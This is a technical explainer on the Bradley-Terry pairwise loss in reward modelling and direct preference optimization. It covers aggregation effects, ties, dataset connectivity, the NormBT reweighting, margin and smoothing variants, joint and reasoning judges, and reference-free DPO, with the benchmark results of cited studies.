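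The Borda ranking can differ from the majority's. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A-B-C and the other 40% rank them B-C-A. A beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. B gets 40% against A but 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the fit puts B first and predicts that about 42% of people prefer A to B. This may be a reasonable compromise, since B is everyone's first or second choice. However, without C in the dataset, the fit would put A first.

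The Borda ranking also doesn't reflect how much a preference matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave it out. The omission is slightly convenient for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money. The learned ranking does match the ranking by average benefit if hidden context only adds the same kind of independent random noise to every response. But the researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons alone.

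Their experiment with HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, shows a practical consequence. Annotators labelled one part of the dataset for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for a model trained on both.

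A similar reversal can happen when everyone wants the same thing but some differences are hard to notice. Xing gives an example in which A is best, B second and C worst. People easily spot B's advantage over C but often miss A's advantage over either. If they prefer A to each of the others 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, every majority is right, yet the fit ranks B above A. A nearly even split can mean that the responses are equally good or that annotators overlooked an important difference.

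### Ties

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie. Developers can drop ties, require annotators to pick a winner, or count each tie as half a win for each side. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the half-win approach in the rankings of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. In the pairwise loss, a half-win means averaging −log σ(d) and −log σ(−d), where d is the difference between the two scores. This pulls the scores together.

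If annotators pick at random when they see no difference, forcing a choice has the same effect on average. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) calculates how much this shrinks the fitted gap under the Rao-Kupper model, in which people declare a tie when the difference they perceive falls below a threshold. If the threshold is set so that a third of comparisons between equally good responses end in ties, then at a true gap of 1 the better response wins 57.6% of the time, loses 15.5% and ties 26.9%. Splitting the ties evenly raises its win rate to 71%, which gives a fitted gap of 0.90. At this threshold, the shrinkage never exceeds ln 1.25, or about 0.22.

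Dropping the ties gives a fitted gap of 1.31, because mostly clear-cut judgments remain. But dropping ties does not always distort the gap. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that in the model the statistician Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, the ratio of wins to losses does not depend on the number of ties. Under that model, dropping them leaves the gap correct. It is safest to record ties when collecting the data and decide later how to treat them. Liu and colleagues found that modelling ties improved training, but their tests used tie labels from language models because few human datasets included ties.

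### Score gaps and connectivity

Even when the model is right, the learned scores become accurate much faster with some datasets than with others. Pukdee and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of test pairs that the learned scores put in the right order. A pair is ordered correctly as long as the error in its estimated score gap is smaller than the true gap, which they call the margin. Accuracy therefore depends on how large the true gaps are and how precisely the data determine them.

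The second factor depends on a quantity called connectivity. If two score functions that the network could learn give almost the same gaps on the training pairs but very different scores on the test responses, the training data provide little basis for choosing between them. For each pair of learnable functions, the relevant ratio is the average squared difference between their training gaps divided by the variance, across test responses, of the difference between their scores. Connectivity is the lowest such ratio over all pairs of functions. With three items and a free score for each, comparing all three pairs equally often gives a connectivity of 3. Comparing only A with B and B with C gives 1.5, and leaving one item out of the comparisons gives zero.

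Up to constants, their guarantee is

accuracy ≥ Pr(true gap ≥ k) − complexity / (k² × connectivity)

for whichever k gives the highest value. The complexity term grows with the flexibility of the network and shrinks with the number of records.

They checked this with 16 artificial items, using a small neural network to define true scores between −1 and 1. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order raised accuracy, especially when there were few records. In another test, they kept the scores fixed and changed how they drew the rejected responses. Connectivity was about 4 when the draw was close to uniform, 0.03 when it strongly favoured the worst responses, and 0.006 when it strongly favoured the best. Accuracy was poor when connectivity was low, and not always good when it was high. Choosing the rejected responses to maximise connectivity helped only when the gaps between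 true scores were already large.

They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. Another reward model supplied the test labels.

| Training data | Learned score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
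| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that connectivity explains differences that the score gaps do not. SHP supports this, since it outperformed the two safety-oriented datasets despite its smaller gaps. But four datasets are little evidence, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. Connectivity, as defined in this test, is 1 when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback's training pairs score only 0.0009 on its own test set. The measure may therefore reflect sampling error in rare kinds of variation as well as differences in subject matter.

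### From tournaments to sparse comparisons

Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model to rate chatbots from repeated matches, much as a chess federation rates players. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, cite 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per chatbot on average. In reward modelling, the items compared are individual responses, and each typically appears in only one comparison. N responses therefore get N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N.

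Reward models work anyway because they compute each score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, instead of estimating each score separately. A comparison between two responses therefore also provides information about similar ones. Statisticians have used features in this way since the 1970s, for instance to predict how a new sports team will do. Sun and colleagues prove that if the true score is a smooth function of the embedding, a neural network trained on embeddings with the pairwise loss approaches the true preference probabilities as comparisons accumulate. The guarantee is of little use if two responses differ in a way that matters to people but barely affects the embedding.

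Sun and colleagues also question whether a reward model needs accurate probabilities. If a developer generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score, only the ranking matters. They call this requirement order consistency. The learned scores must put responses in the same order as the true scores, so any increasing transformation of the true scores will do. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs more than the correct order, because the size of a score difference determines how far the policy shifts toward the higher-scoring response.

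An ordinary classifier can also supply such a ranking. It learns to predict whether a response was chosen or rejected, without seeing the other response in the pair, and its predicted log odds serve as the score. In the example with p₊ and p₋, A is the chosen response in 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, of its appearances. Its log odds are 1.099, the same as its Bradley-Terry score. When each response faces random rivals, the classifier estimates its average win rate, which again gives the Borda ranking. The two methods' rankings can differ when some responses face harder rivals than others, because the classifier cannot adjust for rival strength.

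Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models (three base models and their fine-tuned versions) and two datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. They used an existing reward model in place of human annotators. They then had each trained model pick the best of 500 responses and scored the pick with the existing reward model. The classifiers did better overall and their performance fell less as label errors increased, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

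The simulated errors followed the logistic curve, so the Bradley-Terry model was correct for these labels. The classifiers still usually did better, which makes it hard to argue that ranking requires the pairwise loss. But the experiment had no cycles or conflicting groups of annotators, so it does not show which method handles them better.

Pairing responses to different prompts also improved the results, especially when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality. The stand-in annotator can score any response to any prompt, but the improvement may be harder to achieve with people, who may be unable to judge whether a good recipe is better than a good explanation of gravity.

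### Checks to run on a dataset

To look for cycles, a developer can sample prompts with three responses each, have annotators compare all three pairs, and add the log odds around the loop. The cycle with probabilities of 2/3 gives a sum of 3 ln 2, or 2.08. With 10 labels per pair, the standard error is about 1.2, so random variation could easily hide a cycle or produce a false one. With 50, it is about 0.5, which is small enough to detect the cycle. Checking only whether majority preferences form a cycle is a weaker test. Odds of 3 to 1 for A over B, 3 to 1 for B over C and 1.5 to 1 for A over C pass it, although the Bradley-Terry model requires the last to be 9 to 1.

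To test a larger collection, Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model to Chatbot Arena votes, then simulated new votes from it to see how much apparent cycling would arise by chance. Xing excluded ties (31% of the votes) and rarely compared pairs, which left 32 chatbots and 15,001 votes. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds, against 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The misfit was small, raising the loss by about 0.001 bits per comparison after allowing for noise. These votes combine many prompts and voters, so they are weak evidence about cycles among responses to a single prompt. Where annotators also grade how much better one response is, the tests in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) can use the grades to detect cycles.

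Checking whether annotators agree requires several labels per pair, recorded separately. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found conflicting preferences in 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences. Over 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, rather than annotators' mistakes alone. Bradley-Terry reward models predicted about equally strong preferences on these pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when trained on every individual label. A real network may therefore fail to show even the mild difference in preference strength that an ideal fit would give.

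Asking the same people again, once they have forgotten their answers, helps separate disagreement between people from indecision within each person. If 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, nearly everyone will repeat their choice. If everyone picks A with probability 0.6, only about 52% will. Without repeat labels, a developer can fit the model of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which learns a spread of scores for each response. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but 53% for the two combined.

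To measure connectivity, Pukdee and colleagues suggest starting with linear scores on fixed embeddings. This requires no labels, only the embedding differences for the training pairs and for a sample of pairs from the intended use. A more flexible network can only have lower connectivity, so if connectivity is low for the linear scores, it will be low for the full model too. Given the puzzling UltraFeedback result, connectivity is better suited to comparing candidate datasets of equal size than to setting a minimum that a dataset must meet.

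Calibration means that predicted preference rates match observed ones. A developer can test this by grouping held-out pairs by the model's confidence and checking, for example, that the favoured response wins about 70% of the time when the model predicts 70%. *WildReward* (2026) fitted a logistic curve from score gaps to probabilities on half of its test pairs. On the other half, predicted and observed rates differed by less than 3 percentage points on average. If several people have labelled each pair, the average of their labels directly estimates the pair's true preference rate, which is the target *Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses to train automated judges.

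A well-calibrated model can still have the other problems. A model that predicts 60% for the pair with firmly divided annotators is perfectly calibrated. A model that predicts 50% for every pair in the three-way cycle is also perfectly calibrated if the two responses are put in random order for the check, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Comparing predicted and observed rates separately for each pair reveals the cycle, but only if each pair has enough labels.

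## Training a separate reward model with the loss

A trained reward model can score responses that nobody has compared, and these scores can be used as the reward in reinforcement learning or to pick the best of several responses.

### From language model to score

To make a reward model, a developer takes a language model and replaces the layer that produces next-token probabilities with a linear one that produces a single number:

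s = v·h + b

Here h is the representation, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, v is a list of trainable weights of the same length, and b is a constant. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which the loss uses only the output at the final token. Each token's representation draws only on the text up to that point, so only the last one covers the whole response. Programs pad short texts to a common length, so the code has to find the last real token. It also has to avoid cutting off long responses, because the model would then score an unfinished answer.

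The model reads the prompt with the chosen response and the prompt with the rejected response in separate passes, so neither response affects the other's score. The two scores are combined only in the loss, −log σ(d), where d is the chosen score minus the rejected score. Because b is added to both scores, it cancels out in d.

According to Lambert, most developers train for only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting. *CRISP* (2026), though, trained every parameter of two Qwen3 models for two passes, in batches of 32 pairs. *OR Else* (2026) used three passes over 8,000 pairs, but froze the language model and trained only a small network of about a million parameters on top of it.

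For InstructGPT, people ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and nine responses make 36 pairs. If those pairs are scattered through the dataset, each response appears in eight of them, and the reward model overfits even in a single pass over the data. Lambert explains that developers instead put all of a prompt's pairs in one batch and average their losses, which also stops prompts with many responses from dominating training. The model then processes each response only once, so nine responses take nine forward passes instead of 72.

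### Why a score is not a probability of being good

The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so Lambert is too loose in writing at one point that reward models output the probability of a text being "of high quality". Suppose two responses to a prompt score 2 and 0. Applying σ to each score gives 0.88 and 0.50. Adding 3 to both scores changes these figures to 0.99 and 0.95 but leaves the loss and the predicted preference unchanged. At most, σ(s) is the predicted probability that a response scoring s would beat a response to the same prompt that scores zero, and the training data do not determine what such a response would look like.

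A second mistake is to assume that an outcome that tends to win comparisons is also probable. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with a language model that accurately predicted how often a simulated robot's push would end in each of twelve outcomes. They then trained it on comparisons, using its log-probabilities as scores. In each comparison, a truthful judge preferred whichever of two described outcomes was closer to what had happened. This training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the given situation.

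Suppose, for example, that a cube lands on the left half the time, on the right half the time, and never in the middle. "Middle" is closer to the truth than "right" when the cube lands on the left, and closer than "left" when it lands on the right. So "middle" wins half its comparisons with each side, and the best fit gives all three outcomes a probability of one third. The comparisons did not cause the error in the experiment, because when Shi and colleagues trained on the same ones with a likelihood that included the judge's rule, at most 1.4 points ended up on outcomes that never occurred. They tested only one task and one small model, but the best fit depends only on the true outcomes, the judge and the choice of pairs.

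Because the zero point is arbitrary, developers often centre the scores before reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests subtracting a running mean. A basic reinforcement learning update raises the log-likelihood of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. If all scores are near 100, the update strongly raises the likelihood of every sampled response, and noise obscures the small differences that matter. Subtracting a running mean does not remove the constant specific to each prompt, but subtracting the average score of several responses to the same prompt does.

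### Measuring how good a reward model is

Developers usually measure a reward model by its ranking accuracy on held-out pairs. Noisy labels keep even a perfect model well below 100%. Developers who need probabilities also have to check that the model's probabilities are calibrated.

RewardBench, a widely used public test, reports accuracy in four categories: chat, harder chat comparisons, safety and reasoning. A more practical test is best-of-n selection, in which the reward model chooses the best of n responses and a separate judge grades its choice. In research the judge is usually a larger reward model, which may make some of the same errors as the model being tested.

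### Why similar responses teach the model little

The error weight σ(−d) is meant to make badly ranked pairs count most. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) showed that the distance between the two responses in the model's internal representation also affects how much a pair counts, and can outweigh the error weight.

Write h_w and h_l for the representations of the chosen and rejected responses. The score difference is d = v·(h_w − h_l), so the gradient of the loss with respect to the final layer's weights v has size

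σ(−d) ‖h_w − h_l‖

This is exact. For the rest of the network, let J_w and J_l be the matrices that describe how each representation changes with the parameters. The gradient there is σ(−d) times the size of (J_w − J_l)ᵀv. Xie and colleagues assume that similar representations respond similarly to parameter changes, so that ‖J_w − J_l‖ is at most some constant L times ‖h_w − h_l‖. Combining the two parts gives

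gradient size ≤ σ(−d) · k · ‖h_w − h_l‖, where k = √(1 + (L‖v‖)²)

When the two responses in a pair have tied scores, the pair's error weight is 0.5. The final layer's gradient then has norm 5 if their representations are 10 apart, and 0.5 if they are 1 apart. The change in the score gap d grows with the square of the distance, so a step of size 0.01 on the final layer widens the gap by 0.5 in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

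In one of RewardBench's close pairs, the task is to write a program that finds the largest prime factor of a number n. The two answers differ by one letter. The correct one checks whether each candidate factor j is prime, while the wrong one checks whether n is prime and so always returns 1. When Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly equal score differences, gradients still rose steadily with the distance between the answers. Reasoning had the closest pairs and the smallest gradients of any RewardBench category.

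The model is unlikely to be confidently wrong about very close pairs. The score difference cannot exceed ‖v‖ times the distance, so for these pairs it is near zero and the error weight is near 0.5. Each update barely changes the score difference, so the predicted preference probability also stays near 0.5.

### Reweighting pairs by distance: NormBT

Xie and colleagues propose NormBT, which multiplies each pair's loss by

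μ / (‖h_w − h_l‖ + ε)

where μ is a running average of the distance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. After each batch, the new μ is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's average. Training treats the multiplier as a fixed number and does not try to change the representations to reduce it. If all pairs were equally far apart, every multiplier would be about 1 and NormBT would be the plain loss.

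The ideal multiplier would use the full gradient of the score difference, but that requires an extra backward pass for every pair. The distance is already available and tracks the full gradient well. The correlation was 0.93 for a Gemma model and rose from 0.68 to 0.93 early in training for a Llama model.

With NormBT, the final layer's gradient is about μσ(−d) for every pair. The effect on the scores still grows with distance, but less steeply. In the example above, the far pair's gap now widens ten times as much as the close pair's, instead of a hundred times. Like any reweighting, NormBT also changes which scores fit best when no scores fit the data exactly.

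The main experiment used two small base models, gemma-2b-it and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and two sets of 80,000 pairs. One set was a random sample of Unified-Feedback, which combines several public datasets, and the other was a curated one from the Skywork-Reward project. The four baselines were the plain loss and three variants of it, which the next subsection explains. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each baseline and ran the three variants only on Unified-Feedback. All figures are RewardBench accuracies in percent.

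| Data and base model | Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback, Gemma | Plain | 95.25 | 40.35 | 77.97 | 75.41 | 72.25 |
| | Margin inside | 95.81 | 37.50 | 78.65 | 72.98 | 71.23 |
| | Margin outside | 96.09 | 38.38 | 77.57 | 78.09 | 72.53 |
| | Label smoothing | 93.85 | 37.72 | 75.95 | 72.28 | 69.95 |
| | NormBT | 95.81 | 39.80 | 77.97 | 80.71 | 73.57 |
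| Unified-Feedback, Llama | Plain | 95.53 | 49.89 | 81.69 | 71.70 | 74.70 |
| | Margin inside | 97.77 | 47.59 | 81.28 | 69.97 | 74.15 |
| | Margin outside | 96.65 | 45.83 | 84.05 | 72.81 | 74.84 |
| | Label smoothing | 95.53 | 49.78 | 79.73 | 72.52 | 74.39 |
| | NormBT | 96.93 | 49.78 | 84.19 | 76.93 | 76.96 |
| Skywork, Gemma | Plain | 81.28 | 73.36 | 82.43 | 77.46 | 78.63 |
| | NormBT | 83.80 | 73.46 | 82.50 | 80.71 | 80.12 |
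| Skywork, Llama | Plain | 86.03 | 78.29 | 89.86 | 67.05 | 80.31 |
| | NormBT | 83.80 | 78.73 | 88.78 | 74.60 | 81.48 |

(The paper prints 75.24 as the plain loss's average for Llama on Unified-Feedback, but its four category scores average 74.70.)

NormBT raised reasoning accuracy by 5.30, 5.23, 3.25 and 7.55 points, or 5.3 on average. The overall average rose by 1.2 to 2.3 points. A repeat with five random seeds and 40,000 pairs gave similar gains of 5.16 points (±2.13) on reasoning and 1.46 (±0.61) overall.

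On three harder benchmarks, the gains were 4.1 points on RewardBench 2, 1.1 on RM-Bench and 0.5 on PPE. Accuracy in RM-Bench's code category did not improve, and both models stayed close to 50%. This fits the explanation poorly, since near-identical programs are the standard example of a close pair. In best-of-n selection with up to 402 responses per prompt, a larger reward model trained on the full Unified-Feedback data scored NormBT's picks higher. The researchers did not train a policy with either reward model.

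Without the running average, Gemma's mean score fell to 67.78, well below its score with the plain loss. Ordinary gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, raised Gemma's reasoning score from 75.41 to 77.96, about half of NormBT's gain. Two responses can also be close because they are near-duplicates, which makes the label little better than random. NormBT amplifies those pairs too, so Xie and colleagues caution that noisy datasets may need extra handling.

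The choice of data mattered more than the choice of loss. Switching from Unified-Feedback to the Skywork pairs raised the average score with the plain loss by about 6 points for both base models. Gemma's accuracy on Chat-Hard rose from 40%, which is worse than guessing, to 73%.

### Using ratings and softer labels

Some datasets record how much better the chosen response is, usually as a difference in ratings. The plain loss doesn't use this information, but there are two simple ways to include it.

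Meta's Llama 2 subtracted the rating gap m inside the logistic function:

−log σ(d − m)

If the chosen response has a rating of 5 and the rejected one a rating of 2, then m is 3. At a score difference of 2, the plain error weight is 0.12, but with this margin it is 0.73, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Setting m to zero gives back the plain loss. The rating scale now matters, because a gap of 3 points asks for a score difference that would correspond to a 95% preference under the plain loss. (Some policy-training methods subtract the same constant from every pair instead.)

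The evidence for this version is weak. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, the margin lowered the average for both base models, which they suggest may reflect overfitting to noisy ratings.

The other way is to use the gap as a multiplier outside the logarithm:

−m log σ(d)

If each pair's loss is multiplied by its preference gap m, a pair with m = 3 counts as three ordinary records, and setting m to 1 everywhere gives the plain loss. This weighting changes what the scores mean when people disagree. If 60% of annotators slightly prefer A (m = 1) and 40% strongly prefer B (m = 3), the weighted votes are 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B, so the best fit ranks B first. That may be the better answer, but σ(d), where d is the difference in scores, no longer estimates the share of people who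 prefer each response.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) collected preference strengths directly from annotators and found that the multiplier worked best among the Bradley-Terry versions it tried. People sometimes prefer one of two responses that they rate equally. Asking directly keeps such a pair, whereas a multiplier based on the difference in ratings would be zero and discard it. Xie and colleagues used rating differences and found that the average rose by only 0.3 points for Gemma and 0.1 for Llama, although reasoning improved by 2.7 and 1.1 points, respectively.

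Label smoothing uses no ratings. It treats every label as if it had a small chance α of being wrong:

−(1 − α) log σ(d) − α log σ(−d)

Setting α to zero gives the plain loss. The negative gradient with respect to d is now σ(−d) − α, which reaches zero when the predicted preference is 1 − α. With α = 0.1, this occurs at a score difference of 2.2, and the loss reduces any larger difference. Smoothing therefore keeps the gap finite on pairs where the plain loss would widen it without limit. It did not improve accuracy in these tests, lowering Gemma's average by 2.3 points and Llama's by 0.3. Adding NormBT to the smoothed loss raised Gemma's average to 73.46, almost the same as with NormBT alone.

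### Judges that read both responses together

A joint judge takes both responses as input in one pass, so it can compare them directly, which a model that scores them separately cannot do. It outputs a single number f and is trained with the loss −log σ(f). The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which f is the difference between two separate scores. Without that restriction, a joint judge can represent preferences that no set of scores can reproduce, including cycles in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

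*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a reward model for robots. The model takes a video of a robot attempting a task and predicts the robot's progress at each frame. It is also trained on pairs of videos to predict which attempt went better. One version scored each video separately with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the other processed both videos together. The test videos came from scenes absent from the training data.

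| Measure | Separate scores | Joint reading |
|---|---|---|
| Progress rises over time in successful videos (correlation) | 0.862 | 0.945 |
| Correct order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts (Kendall's τ) | 0.325 | 0.643 |
| Final reward for success minus final reward for failure | 0.242 | 0.320 |

Kendall's τ is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one, so the improvement is large. However, all three measures evaluate the progress predictions, which the model makes from one video at a time. The experiment shows that joint reading trained the shared network better, but it did not test which version predicts preferences more accurately.

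Results for text are mixed. Feng, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* that a joint judge sometimes beat the plain Bradley-Terry model on helpfulness and harmlessness, but consistently did worse on instruction following and mathematics. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists results for two 27-billion-parameter models from DeepSeek. The joint judge averaged 69.0 over four benchmarks and the separate scorer 68.6. Without RewardBench, which has known contamination problems, the separate scorer led by 64.3 to 62.9.

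Joint judges are also slower to use. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 passes, versus 16 for scoring each response separately. Running each pair in both orders, to cancel any bias towards the first or second position, takes 240.

### Judges that reason before scoring

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a model that outputs a score directly tends to learn surface features, such as a polite tone or a lot of detail, because these often accompany better responses. Having the model write an assessment before scoring may reduce this problem.

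Feng and colleagues have a language model write out reasoning about a response, then ask it whether the response is good. The probability of "Yes" serves as the response's strength in the original Bradley-Terry formula, p_w/(p_w + p_l). This probability varies with the reasoning, so the strength is its average over all the reasoning the model could have written. The loss is therefore the logarithm of a ratio of averages, which differs from the average of the ordinary losses computed for each sample of reasoning.

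Suppose the rejected response always scores 0.5. The chosen response scores 0.9 after one thought and 0.1 after another, and the two thoughts are equally likely. The chosen response's average score is also 0.5, so the predicted preference is 50% and the correct loss is 0.693. Averaging the losses for the two thoughts instead gives 1.117.

Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization estimates the gradient of the correct loss from four sampled thoughts per response. The usual error weight becomes p_l/(p_w + p_l), where p_w and p_l are the "Yes" probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses, averaged over their sampled thoughts. For the chosen response, the update increases the likelihood of each thought in proportion to its share of the total "Yes" probability, so the thought that led to 0.9 is reinforced nine times as strongly as the one that led to 0.1. For the rejected response, the update reduces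 the likelihood of each thought by the same rule.

The experiments compared this with a common shortcut, which trains the judge by standard reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for picking the preferred response and 0 otherwise. The figures are accuracies on held-out pairs.

| Base model and method | Helpful and harmless | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, shortcut with joint reading | 64.7 | 52.2 | 53.7 |
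| Qwen2.5-7B, new method | 70.4 | 61.4 | 85.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, plain Bradley-Terry, no thoughts | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, new method without the error weight | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, new method | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |

Judges trained with the shortcut did substantially worse than plain Bradley-Terry models, so reasoning alone did not help. Much of the new method's advantage over its stripped-down version comes from the error weight. With Llama, the new method beats the plain loss by 1.3, 2.7 and 4.4 points, but with 800 to 1,000 test pairs per task, only the gain in mathematics is about twice its standard error. The judge must also generate up to 1,000 tokens about each response, while a plain reward model needs a single pass.

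### What strong reward models use

Several of the best-known open reward models use the plain loss with carefully chosen data. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes the two Skywork-Reward models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, as Bradley-Terry models trained on 80,000 curated public pairs. The smaller one scores 93.1 on RewardBench in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), whose more elaborate model scores 93.6. *HelpSteer2-Preference* found that predicting ratings directly worked about as well as the Bradley-Terry loss. Combining the two gave 94.1, the top RewardBench score in October 2024. New human data continue to appear, including more than 40,000 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

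Reward models that score high on RewardBench do not always score high on other benchmarks. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports that the larger Skywork model scores 93.8 on RewardBench but averages 57.8 on three other benchmarks. DeepSeek's Bradley-Terry model scores 81.7 on RewardBench and averages 64.3 on the other three. A DeepSeek judge of the same size that reasons before judging averages 64.5, nearly the same. The paper's own 32-billion-parameter model, which predicts a probability for each possible rating instead of a single score, reaches 68.5. It also uses a newer base model, so the change of loss may not explain the whole gain.

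## Training the language model itself without a reference

There are two ways to derive the plain reference-free loss. The first is to substitute the policy's log-likelihood into the pairwise logistic loss, which takes one line but doesn't justify treating a probability as a measure of quality. The second starts from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which provides a justification.

### The log-likelihood as a score

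Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x. If the score is β log π(y|x), the pairwise logistic loss −log σ(d) becomes the plain reference-free loss:

loss = −log σ(β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x))

With β = 1, the predicted preference rate simplifies to π(y_w|x) / (π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)), which is the original Bradley-Terry formula with the policy's probabilities as the strengths. This is the probability that the policy produces the chosen response, given that it produces one of the two.

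The log-likelihoods of two long responses can easily differ by tens, far more than the log odds of most human preferences, so β is usually well below 1. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tried values of 0.01 and 0.1 for losses that do not divide the log-likelihood by response length.

If both responses open with the same words, the shared tokens have identical log-probabilities, which cancel from the score difference. The pair therefore gives a training signal only from the first token where the responses differ.

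### From a KL penalty to DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback. For each prompt, the best policy maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward, π_ref is the reference model and the average E runs over the policy's own responses. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. To solve this, define a new distribution:

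π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β)

The sum Z(x), known as the partition function, runs over every possible response and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the KL divergence depends on the policy π, and it is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Its probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled to sum to 1.

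A language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to compute Z(x) directly. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by solving for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Both responses in a record answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels from the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry model, with the policy in training in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

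−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

Rafailov and colleagues proved that any reward function can be written in this form, up to a constant for each prompt, as long as the reference gives every response a nonzero probability. In their summarization test, judged by GPT-4, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

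However, the DPO loss has no separate penalty for moving away from the reference. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the KL constraint holds only at the optimum, not during training.

### Replacing the reference with a constant

Regrouping the terms of the DPO score difference separates the policy from the reference:

β[log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)] − β[log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)]

The second bracket is the reference margin. If the reference gives both responses the same probability, the margin is zero and the plain loss remains.

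A real language model does not give all responses the same probability, and no distribution can do so over infinitely many strings. A cap on length leaves a finite number of responses, N. The KL divergence from a uniform reference is then log N minus the policy's entropy, where entropy is the average of −log π and measures how spread out the policy's responses are. Because log N is constant, the plain loss corresponds to maximising reward plus β times entropy. The entropy term favours variety but does not keep the policy close to the starting model. Raheja and Pochhi describe a theorem in which a policy collapses onto the single highest-reward response, but it concerns reward maximisation with no entropy term.

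The code that Rafailov and colleagues published subtracts the reference margin from the policy's in one line. Setting the reference margin to zero in that line gives the plain loss. However, the function also returns a reward for each response, which a separate line computes relative to the reference. A developer who changes only the loss will therefore log rewards that don't match the scores used in training. Setting the reference log-likelihoods to zero at the top of the function removes the reference from both the loss and the rewards.

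Some training libraries have an option to ignore the supplied reference model. Cerebras' *Source code for modelzoo.common.pytorch.model_utils.DPOLoss*, adapted from Hugging Face's TRL library, calls this option `reference_free` and implicitly replaces the supplied model with one that gives all responses equal probability. EasyDeL has an option of the same name, off by default. A second EasyDeL setting forces the use of the reference model even when `reference_free` is on, so developers need to check both.

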